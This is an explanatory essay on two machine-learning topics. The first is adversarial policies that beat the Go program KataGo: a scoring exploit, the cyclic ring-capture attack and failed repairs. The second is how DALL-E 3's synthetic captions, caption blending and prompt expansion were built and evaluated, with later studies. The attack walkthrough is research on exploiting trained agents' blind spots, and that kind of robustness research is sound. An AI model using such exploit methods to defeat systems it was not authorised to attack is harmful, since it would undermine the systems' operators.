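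The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few hopeless stones scattered around KataGo's territory, got KataGo to pass too early, and then passed as well to end the game. Human players would have removed the hopeless stones, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules they stay on the board, and the territory around them doesn't count for KataGo. The researchers stopped this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while doing so could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

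They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically forecasts a win with more than 99% confidence, and the forecast often collapses only one move before the capture.

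This cyclic attack, named after the ring, won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it far stronger than the best human players, the attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack won 72% of 50 games. Longer search makes KataGo's evaluation of the decisive positions more accurate, but it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

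The adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat any amateur, but the adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary with only about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong self-play programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method to beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 simulations per move.

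### People repeating the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. On the KGS server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it nine free stones. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

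In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than the best people. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match. But he received two free stones in the deciding game and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reported from Hong Kong. By contrast, an amateur who knew the trick could give KataGo nine stones and still win, though the versions and conditions differed.

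Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players and making messy moves. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is untested, and AlphaGo might have resisted the attack, but the results against other self-play programs make his claim quite plausible.

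### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. With this training, KataGo was winning 94.1% of its games against the original adversary without any search by May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website.

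But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers tested later versions of Wu's defence and two defences of their own.

For one of their defences, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary until KataGo learned to win, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, but it remained vulnerable to the next one.

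The other defence tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. So Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but new adversaries could also beat it with cyclic attacks.

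The table gives the results of attacks that the researchers trained or retrained against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
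| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues. All the search budgets in the table are well above the 64 simulations per move at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman.

The gift attack was new and involved no ring. KataGo gives away two stones to set up a recapture of one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

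More search and more defensive training made attacks harder, but in these experiments neither prevented them. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version ran 512 simulations per move, though the adversary had been trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent. At 4,096 simulations, it won only 4%. The adversary from the ninth round, which had more training, still won 42% at 65,536.

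A newer network design has produced more encouraging results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers and had their program play the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings in which a ring already existed. A purely convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first repair had also looked successful until a new adversary was trained against it.

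### Why so many games left a gap

The labels in KataGo's training data were correct, because the rules determined the winner of every finished game. But the games that would have exposed the weakness were missing or too rare to make a difference, and correct labels on the other games could not make up for that.

Self-play can easily fail to produce such games, because both players use the same network. If that network rates the ring as safe, it also predicts that the side trying to capture it will lose, so the attacker's search avoids the moves that would win. Random noise can change an occasional move, but the attack takes a long series of moves that the network rates as bad. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero also resigned training games that looked clearly lost and played only 10% of them to the end, so many games would have ended before the capture could take place.

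Tseng and colleagues reason similarly. After results with the vision transformer ruled out convolutional networks as the cause, they named self-play as a likely remaining one, because a program has little reason to explore when its only opponent reasons identically. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to remove easily discovered weaknesses. It probably does remove those that come up in the program's own style of play.

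Training on human games doesn't seem to protect a network either. Ju and colleagues trained the Go networks in their 19 by 19 experiments on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary. Strong players rarely let anyone build and capture a giant ring, so their games probably contain few examples of it. These networks were much smaller than KataGo's, and every test game began with the ring in place, so the result isn't directly comparable to KataGo's. But it suggests that the weakness comes from situations missing from the training data, whether people or programs produced that data.

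Adding the missing examples has not been enough. The nine-round version of KataGo could defeat the many cyclic attacks it had trained on, but it failed against variants that differed mainly in the size, shape or position of the groups. These differences are minor to a human player, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The networks seem to have learned particular rings instead of the general rule that a surrounded group without a safe eye can die, whatever its shape.

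Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might still protect the program, because learning to defend against any one known attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. The team also suggests training against a population of different opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II, so that the program regularly plays opponents that don't share its mistakes.

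## How the captions for DALL-E 3 were made

The pictures OpenAI collected for DALL-E 3 often had poor captions, whereas KataGo's training games had correct labels. An image generator learns what a phrase looks like from the pictures paired with it. If the caption for a photograph of three lamps above a bathtub doesn't mention the lamps, the generator can't learn from it how to draw three of something or put one thing above another.

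### What web captions leave out

Betker and colleagues list four kinds of detail that captions often omit: background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text in the picture. Many captions are also wrong or irrelevant.

Carelessness is only part of the reason. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) points out that web accessibility guidelines ask for alt text that conveys an image's meaning and intent, which need not be a literal description. The alt text of a portrait may name the sitter and the photographer but leave out the clothes, the pose and the background. Some alt text also contains unrelated text. In one example from the paper, the alt text for a photograph of a motorcycle starts with the model of the bike and ends with bedroom furniture and home design ideas.

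The bathtub photograph from the DALL-E 3 paper has three texts, the original and two that OpenAI's captioner wrote.

| Text | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 4 words | The name of a plumbing shop's website |
| Short synthetic caption | 9 words | A modern white bathtub on a wooden floor |
| Descriptive synthetic caption | 75 words | The tub's style and colour, the wooden wall behind it, three lights hanging above it, a large window, a potted plant and the mood of the room |

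The long caption includes background objects, a count, several positions and a colour. Some of its wording resembles a property advertisement, such as the "serene and relaxing ambiance" and the lights that add "a touch of sophistication".

### The captioner's objective

A captioner is a language model that takes a picture as an extra input. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

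L(t) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁; Θ)

Here t is a text, tⱼ is its j-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ is the model's weights. P is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. AlphaGo's imitation stage had the same kind of objective, with human moves in place of tokens.

The captioner also needs information about the picture. Even a small picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, which is an inefficient input for a language model. Betker and colleagues therefore used CLIP, which condenses a picture into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. CLIP's training places the embedding of a picture close to the embedding of a text that matches it. With the embedding added, the objective becomes

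L(t, i) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁; zⱼ; F(i); Θ)

where i is the picture and F(i) is its CLIP embedding. Betker and colleagues never define zⱼ. Later in the paper, z with other subscripts stands for CLIP embeddings, which F(i) already covers for the picture, so the symbol may be a leftover.

Suppose the text is "a white bathtub" and each word is one token. Without the picture, the model might give the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, and the sum of their natural logarithms is about −9.2. With the picture, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, and the sum rises to about −3.0. Training increases this sum, so it favours weights that use the picture.

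### Learning from the same poor captions

OpenAI trained the captioner on the same kind of image-text pairs that it wanted to improve. Betker and colleagues combined the objective above with CLIP's own, following a method that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, had developed at Google. CoCa minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = λ_Con · L_Con + λ_Cap · L_Cap

L_Cap is the captioning objective with its sign reversed, and the two λs set how much each loss counts. L_Con, the contrastive loss, compares N pictures with N texts at once:

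L_Con = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ) + log ( exp(yᵢ·xᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(yᵢ·xⱼ/σ) ) ]

The embedding of the i-th picture is xᵢ and the embedding of its text is yᵢ. Their product xᵢ·yᵢ is larger the more similar they are, and σ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The left-hand term is close to zero when the model can pick out the right text for each picture, and the right-hand term is close to zero when it can pick out the right picture for each text.

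Neither loss does much to encourage detail that the original texts lack. The word "plumbing" is enough to match the bathtub with its alt text when the other pictures show a quilt and a jar of rhubarb. The captioning loss even penalises extra detail, because any probability the model gives to a sentence about lamps leaves less for the words in the original text. Betker and colleagues report that the resulting model was a good captioner but had the same faults as its training data, including "a reluctance to describe details". Segalis and colleagues similarly found that PaLI, a Google captioner trained mainly on comparable data, wrote accurate but terse captions. It described the motorcycle picture only as a motorcycle with a black background.

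It is unclear how much information about a picture's layout reached OpenAI's captioner. CoCa passes 256 vectors per picture to the part that writes the caption and only one to the contrastive loss, because in early tests a single vector helped with recognising the whole picture, while more vectors helped with tasks that depend on particular regions. Betker and colleagues refer to a single embedding function, F(i), and don't say how many vectors it produces. They also call the function pre-trained, but then describe training the captioner and a CLIP objective together.

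### Two small sets of captions

OpenAI next fine-tuned the captioner, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The researchers first built a small set of captions that described only the main subject of each picture. Training on this set produced the captioner that wrote the short synthetic captions. They then built a set of long captions that also covered the surroundings, visible text, style and colouring, and went back to the base captioner to train a second captioner on them. Betker and colleagues took special care to include prominent words from the picture in the captions, though they don't explain how.

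*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* also doesn't say how large the two sets of captions were or who wrote them. This matters because these captions determined what the captioner would mention about every other picture. If people wrote them, a modest amount of human work guided the whole relabelling, and if another model did, DALL-E 3 had a further teacher that the paper doesn't name. OpenAI's credits in *About DALL·E 3* list researchers, product staff and lawyers but no caption writers. This is only weak evidence that people didn't write the captions, since AI companies often hire contractors for such work.

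Segalis and colleagues published a nearly identical method in the same month as the DALL-E 3 paper, using captions written by people. Raters described each of 100 pictures twice, once in a short sentence and once in one or two detailed ones. The team fine-tuned PaLI on these 200 captions for 300 steps of 64 examples each, which repeated each caption about 96 times. Raters then gave the model's long captions for 100 random pictures an average of 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 2.9 for alt text.

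A hundred pictures can't teach a model what most of the world looks like, so PaLI must already have been able to recognise far more than its captions included, and fine-tuning mainly changed which details it wrote down. The same is probably true of OpenAI's captioner. If so, the small sets mattered more for showing it what a good caption includes than for adding to its knowledge.

Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, suspected that captioners invent details partly because models wrote much of the data used to fine-tune them. So they fine-tuned their own captioner on descriptions by human annotators. A language model rewrote these descriptions in different lengths and styles, with strict instructions to add nothing.

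### Blending in the original text

OpenAI ran both fine-tuned captioners on its whole image dataset, so each picture had its original text, a short synthetic caption and a long one. Each time DALL-E 3's training procedure selected a picture, it chose at random between a synthetic caption (95% chance) and the original text (5%). Betker and colleagues don't state that all the synthetic captions in this mixture were long, but their discussion of how to prompt the model implies that most were.

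In a batch of 2,048 pictures, the size OpenAI used for its smaller test models, about 102 would have their original text. A picture used 20 times in training would appear with its original text once on average, but there would be a 36% chance that it never appeared with that text.

Betker and colleagues kept some of the original human-written captions because image models pick up accidental regularities in their training text. Their example is a model whose training captions all begin with a space, which then fails on prompts that don't. A captioner's output has many such regularities, and some are hard to notice. Its captions may always be in lower case, end with a full stop, begin with "a" or be about the same length. In the published examples, all of the synthetic captions are in lower case, and the long bathtub caption uses "a touch of" twice. People write less uniformly, so their captions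 expose the image model to a wider range of styles.

The weakness in this argument is that alt text doesn't much resemble what people type into an image generator either. Segalis and colleagues compared their synthetic captions and alt text with MS-COCO, a standard collection of human-written picture descriptions that they used as a stand-in for prompts. The synthetic captions were closer to MS-COCO than alt text was, as measured by CLIP embeddings. They also read at about a fourth-grade level, compared with an eighth-grade level for alt text. The original alt text is probably valuable more for its variety than for any likeness to prompts.

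Alt text is also worth keeping because it contains names. A captioner can describe the arches and the river in a photograph of a little-known bridge, but the bridge's name may appear only on the web page. Lai and colleagues counted more distinct entities in the alt text of a sample of 17,500 pictures than in any of their kinds of synthetic caption. Betker and colleagues don't mention this benefit.

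Later developers have tried to keep such names in the caption itself. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a captioner that reads the web text along with the picture when their CLIP score indicates a moderate match. Lai and colleagues tried a similar fusion when training CLIP models and found that simply mixing synthetic captions with alt text worked better.

### Why DALL-E 3 needed long prompts

The captioner's most important tendency, writing long descriptions, remained after blending. A model trained almost entirely on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but users often type only a few words. Betker and colleagues concluded that their models also needed "highly descriptive captions" at the time of use to perform their best. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, later confirmed this trade-off in controlled experiments on other image models. Long training captions made the models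 better overall but worse on short prompts, and rewriting the prompts reduced the problem.

To address this, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand each request before the image model received it. OpenAI instructed GPT-4 to write a single description of 15 to 80 words, a range that includes the 75-word bathtub caption, and gave it sample exchanges to imitate. In one, a request for a frog playing dominoes becomes a description of a frog in a jacket and jeans, playing against an elderly raccoon on a table with a green cloth. GPT-4 can also clarify a confusing request. It rewrote one test prompt, a badly misspelled description of a boat, as an ordinary sentence about a small vessel with oars, sails or an engine.

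According to OpenAI's guide *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*, the expansion was at first compulsory for developers using the company's programming interface (API). In the guide's example, a seven-word prompt for an infinite grid of cubes became a 54-word prompt that specified the perspective, the light and that the picture was a digital rendering.

Rewriting a prompt can add things the user never asked for, such as the raccoon in the frog example. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that rewriting may change what a prompt means, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human. OpenAI also used this step to make changes unrelated to caption length, removing the names of public figures, replacing brands with generic descriptions and specifying more varied groups of people.

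Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much prompt rewriting hurts users who know exactly what they want. They showed each of 1,893 participants a target picture and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce it, using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. They scored each image by how close its CLIP embedding was to the target's. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but rewriting erased 58% of the improvement.

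GPT-4 still did some rewriting despite the hidden instruction, so prompt expansion may have hurt performance on this task more than measured. But copying a picture is close to the worst case for prompt expansion, since any detail that GPT-4 invents is likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea of what they want might welcome invented details.

Varying the length of the training captions can also reduce the problem. Segalis and colleagues got their best results from an even mixture of short and long ones. OpenAI had also produced short captions for every picture, but Betker and colleagues tested them only as an alternative to the long ones and report no mixture of the two.

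Newer systems often combine these measures. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the company MOSI Intelligence, describes an image generator that trains on 20% original and 80% synthetic captions where both are available. The synthetic captions come in three lengths, usually in equal shares. GPT-6 expands short requests into detailed layouts. OpenAI reused recaptioning and prompt expansion for its video generator Sora, as it explained in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024).

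### Five models in a chain

The finished system depended on five models, and only one of them was the image generator.

| Model | Job | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Condenses a picture into an embedding | Captioning |
| Captioner | Writes a description from the embedding | Captioning |
| T5, the text encoder | Turns a caption or prompt into vectors | Training and use |
| Image model | Produces a picture that fits those vectors | Training and use |
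| GPT-4 | Expands the user's request | Use |

In OpenAI's test versions of the image model, an autoencoder first shrinks a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 vectors. The main network learns to remove noise from such grids, guided by the caption, so that it can later turn pure noise into a new picture. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI scaled this network up and trained a new decoder to turn the finished grid back into pixels, which improved faces and lettering. It then distilled the decoder so that it runs in two steps.

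The design works only if GPT-4 and the captioner write in similar ways, although they never interact. The image model learns from the captioner's text, so GPT-4 has to turn whatever the user types into the same kind of text.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

Betker and colleagues state that they don't cover the training or implementation of DALL-E 3. They leave out the number of pictures, the size of the captioner, the version of CLIP it used, the balance between its two training objectives and the origin of the fine-tuning captions. They also mention "several other improvements" to the image model without describing most of them. The recipe is clear enough for others to imitate, as Segalis and colleagues' version and later systems show, but nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce DALL-E 3 itself. Testing it from outside has also become harder, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page for developers now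 lists the model as shut down.

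## What the caption experiments showed, then and since

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI tested recaptioning on smaller image models before training DALL-E 3, to find out which kind of caption worked best and how much of the original text to keep. Other teams have since repeated parts of the experiment with open models and different captioners, and one team used human judges.

### Three kinds of caption

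The researchers trained identical image models on the same pictures and changed only the captions. One model trained on original captions alone, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Each trained for 500,000 steps of 2,048 pictures, or about a billion pictures counting repeats. Each model then generated 50,000 images from captions in an evaluation set.

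The researchers scored these images with the CLIP score. CLIP turns the image into an embedding zᵢ and the caption into an embedding zₜ, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100:

C = 100 · (zᵢ · zₜ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zₜ‖)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction would score 100, but even a real photograph and its own caption usually score a little above 30. Betker and colleagues ran the comparison once with original captions and once with descriptive synthetic ones.

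"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" presents the results as curves, without exact figures. On original captions, the two models trained on synthetic text scored only slightly higher than the one trained on original text. The gap was smaller than 1.4 points, because the whole chart runs from about 25.8 to 27.2 and that range includes the models' progress during training. On descriptive captions the gain was much larger, on a chart that runs from 31.0 to 33.5.

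The small gain in the first test is the better evidence, because the model trained on original captions had the advantage there and still came last. In the second test, the model trained on descriptive captions had an advantage because the same captioner had written both its training text and the test captions.

Betker and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion when they wrote that there is "no downside to using synthetic captions" for training image models. An average over 50,000 images can easily hide a loss of rare names or unusual subjects, and the same paper later reports that models trained this way need long prompts.

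All three models scored higher on descriptive captions than on original ones, even the two that had never trained on descriptive captions. Betker and colleagues take this as a sign that synthetic captions fit their pictures more closely. The scores on descriptive captions also fluctuated less during training. They think this supports the idea that recaptioning works like averaging, since it replaces the quirks of individual web captions with one consistent way of describing pictures.

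### How much original text to keep

For the second experiment, the researchers trained four models on blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Midway through, they dropped the 65% model because it was far behind on every test. Among the other three, the CLIP score rose with the share of synthetic captions.

The differences were again small, in a chart that covers only 0.7 points. But the researchers measured them on original captions, and the model whose training text contained 5% original captions did better than the one with 20%.

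The experiment didn't include a model trained on 100% synthetic captions. The trend up to 95% would, if anything, favour dropping the original text, so the decision to keep 5% rests on the argument about a captioner's habits, not on a measurement.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Both experiments include a model trained on 95% descriptive captions and tested on original ones. It scores at most about 27.2 in the first chart and at least 29.1 in the second. Betker and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is larger than any gap between models on original captions. They may have changed a setting for generating the images. The comparisons within each chart can still be valid, but CLIP scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

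### DALL-E 3's own scores

OpenAI compared the finished DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. DrawBench is a set of prompts designed to be difficult, with misspellings, odd combinations and exact counts. The last three rows come from T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a model gives each object the right attribute.

| Test | Judge | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
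|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO captions | CLIP score | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, original prompts | GPT-4 with vision | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | GPT-4 with vision | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colours | Question-answering model | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Shapes | Question-answering model | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Textures | Question-answering model | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

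Betker and colleagues warn against attributing these numbers to synthetic captions. DALL-E 3 had many other improvements over DALL-E 2, and the researchers lacked the time and computing power to test each one separately. They also didn't check whether MS-COCO pictures had ended up in the training data.

The two DrawBench rows come closer to isolating the effect of the captions, because they compare each model with itself. Expanding the prompts with GPT-4 raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 points, DALL-E 2's by 3.4 and Stable Diffusion XL's by 4.2. A model trained on long captions should benefit most from long prompts, so this fits OpenAI's account. But a larger model with a better text encoder might also benefit more from long prompts, whatever captions it was trained on.

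### How far to trust the judges

OpenAI's captioner received each picture as a CLIP embedding, and a CLIP model also scored the generated images. If CLIP embeddings lose a detail, such as which of two objects is on the left, the captioner can't describe it reliably, and an image that gets it wrong won't score lower.

Segalis and colleagues found a clear sign that such scores can mislead. One of their tests of Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to process its prompts, used a CLIP-based measure of how well images match their captions. The generated images scored between 91 and 94, while the real photographs people had written the captions for scored only 84.

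Length is another problem, because the standard CLIP model accepts at most 77 tokens. Unless OpenAI found a way around this, the end of a caption as long as the 75-word bathtub description didn't affect its CLIP score. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) had people vote on captions for a new open dataset of 103.8 million pictures. CLIP scores agreed poorly with the votes, because the longest captions exceeded the limit. Scores from LongCLIP, a version that accepts up to 248 tokens, agreed better.

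Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, compared standard CLIP with LongCLIP on 400,000 web pictures, using the original captions and captions from two open captioners. Standard CLIP scored the synthetic captions higher, at 33.1 and 32.6 against 31.6 for the originals. LongCLIP scored them lower, at 31.3 and 31.4 against 32.4. This weakens Betker and colleagues' inference from higher CLIP scores that synthetic captions fit their pictures better, although people who voted in Aubin and colleagues' study did prefer the longer machine captions to the original web text.

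GPT-4 with vision, the judge for DrawBench, had different weaknesses. OpenAI instructed it not to nitpick and to accept slightly deformed objects. Betker and colleagues noticed that it did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, particularly those asking for a specific number of objects.

Human raters chose between two images made from the same caption. On 170 prompts typical of real use, DALL-E 3 received an Elo rating of 153 for following the prompt, compared with −105 for Midjourney 5.2, a commercial rival, and −190 for Stable Diffusion XL. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between DALL-E 3 and Midjourney means raters would prefer DALL-E 3's image about 82% of the time. The same calculation gives about 56% for style and about 53% for coherence, which covers details such as plausible hands and faces.

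The comparison of prompt following gave DALL-E 3 some advantage because raters judged the images against the expanded caption, a kind of text that DALL-E 3 had trained on and its rivals probably had not. Human raters also preferred DALL-E 3 on DrawBench, but they ranked Stable Diffusion XL above DALL-E 2, whereas GPT-4 ranked DALL-E 2 higher.

Human judgment is the only check here that doesn't depend on another model, but OpenAI used it only on finished systems, which differ in much more than their captions. For the tests that changed only the captions, Betker and colleagues report only CLIP scores in detail.

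### A caption test with human raters

Segalis and colleagues ran the missing comparison in the same month, though with a weaker model and long captions that averaged only 21 words. They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on alt text and another on a mixture of short and long synthetic captions, and left a third unchanged. Comparing the alt-text copy with the unchanged one shows how much of any gain comes from further training alone.

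Raters looked at four images for each of 200 MS-COCO prompts and selected those that followed the prompt. They selected 29.3% of the unchanged model's images, 33.4% of those from the copy trained on alt text and 48.1% of those from the copy trained on synthetic captions. On DrawBench, the corresponding figures were 15.6%, 13.2% and 22.1%. Better captions therefore accounted for most of the improvement on MS-COCO and all of it on DrawBench.

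Part of the improvement was in how the model handled relations between objects. When asked for a pizza near a pineapple, the original model put the pineapple on the pizza, while the model trained on recaptioned images put it next to the pizza. The score on an automatic measure of correct positions rose from 57.6 to 62.4.

Segalis and colleagues also separated two reasons why synthetic captions might help: they resemble users' prompts more than alt text does, and they contain more information about each picture. Short captions were closer to users' prompts, while long ones were more informative. The results fit this distinction. Training on short captions improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images as a group with real ones and is better when lower, from 17.9 to 14.9. But a detector found the requested objects only slightly more often, 79.8% of the time instead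 of 78.9%. Training on long captions raised that rate to 84.6% but improved FID a little less, to 15.6. The mixture came close to the better result on both measures.

### Mistakes that came from the captioner

Betker and colleagues describe two weaknesses in DALL-E 3 that they trace to its captioner. The captioner was unreliable at stating where objects were, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". The captioner also invented facts. It often made up a genus and species for a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed on it. With birds, it either invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 in turn was unreliable at drawing particular species, and the paper includes the plant *Arum dioscoridis* among its examples of failure.

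"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" attributes a third weakness, missing or extra letters in written words, to the text encoder, T5. The encoder passes on tokens that stand for whole words, so the image model has to map them to letters.

The explanation for the first two weaknesses is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test it by correcting the captions and retraining the model. Later results on GenEval, which uses short prompts about objects and checks the images mainly with an object detector, are more mixed. In a table compiled by Aubin and colleagues, DALL-E 3 scores 0.43 for position, so it fails more than half of those prompts, but DALL-E 2 scores only 0.10 and Stable Diffusion XL 0.15. Captions that describe position unreliably may still have been better than web captions, which rarely mention it, though other changes to DALL-E 3 could also explain the higher score.

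More surprisingly, DALL-E 3 scores 0.47 for counting, slightly below DALL-E 2's 0.49, even though recaptioning was supposed to supply the number of objects. OpenAI's automated judge could hardly have detected this lack of progress, since it couldn't count reliably either. Newer models have largely overcome the problems with both position and counting, and Qwen-Image, released in 2025, scores 0.76 and 0.89 on them respectively.

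False statements remained common in machine captions after DALL-E 3. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each object named in a caption was in the picture. By this measure, 17% and 20% of the objects named by the two captioners were absent, compared with 19% for the original web text. The machine captions were therefore about as accurate as the web text, but they named about three times as many objects, so each one contained more false statements as well as more true ones. Yu and colleagues also found that differences in caption quality carried over to image models fine-tuned on the captions.

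*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that only 48% of the captions from an off-the-shelf captioner with 7 billion weights were free of invented content. Further training raised this share considerably. Another remedy is to give the captioner the facts. When Zeng and colleagues captioned pictures of text for i1, they supplied the correct wording so that the captioner didn't have to read it from the image. This might also have helped with OpenAI's botanical drawings wherever the web page gave the right name.

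### Accuracy, detail and the choice of captioner

Long captions leave out less of a picture but contain more false statements about it. A caption has high precision if most of what it says is true, and high recall if it mentions most of what is in the picture. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) describes image models trained on human-written captions that varied in both. Precision and recall both affected how well the images matched their prompts, but precision had the larger effect. Models trained on machine captions behaved similarly. OpenAI's second round of fine-tuning had aimed mainly at recall.

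To test the effect of the captioner directly, Zeng and colleagues captioned the roughly 14 million pictures in ImageNet-22K with five open captioners and trained an image model on each set of captions. The choice of captioner made a substantial difference, which supports Betker and colleagues' prediction that a better captioner would lead to a better image model. But the captioners that gave the best results also tended to write longer captions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from accuracy and how much from length.

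### Short prompts after long captions

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much long training captions hurt a model's performance on short prompts. They trained six models on different mixtures of long and short synthetic captions, then tested each on GenEval with three versions of the prompts: the short originals, each original repeated 12 times, and paragraph-length expansions written by a language model.

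| Long captions in training | Short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on short prompts and 0.73 on rewritten ones. Repeating the short prompts raised its score to 0.49. Repetition adds no information, so most of the gap must have come from the prompts' length. The model trained only on short captions did worse when the prompts were repeated.

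Zeng and colleagues recommend training only on long captions and rewriting users' prompts, which is close to what OpenAI did in 2023. Their table doesn't fully support training only on long captions. The model trained on 60% long captions did just as well as the long-only model on rewritten prompts and scored more than twice as high on short ones. A mixture looks better for anyone who wants the option of not rewriting prompts.

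These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's first experiment, in which a model trained on 95% descriptive captions beat the baseline even on original captions. The difference is probably due to the metrics. An image can get a high CLIP score if it generally resembles the text, but it fails GenEval if it has two apples instead of three. The 5% of original text in OpenAI's training mix may have helped, but it is a less likely explanation because even 20% short captions left a large loss in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

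### One captioner or several

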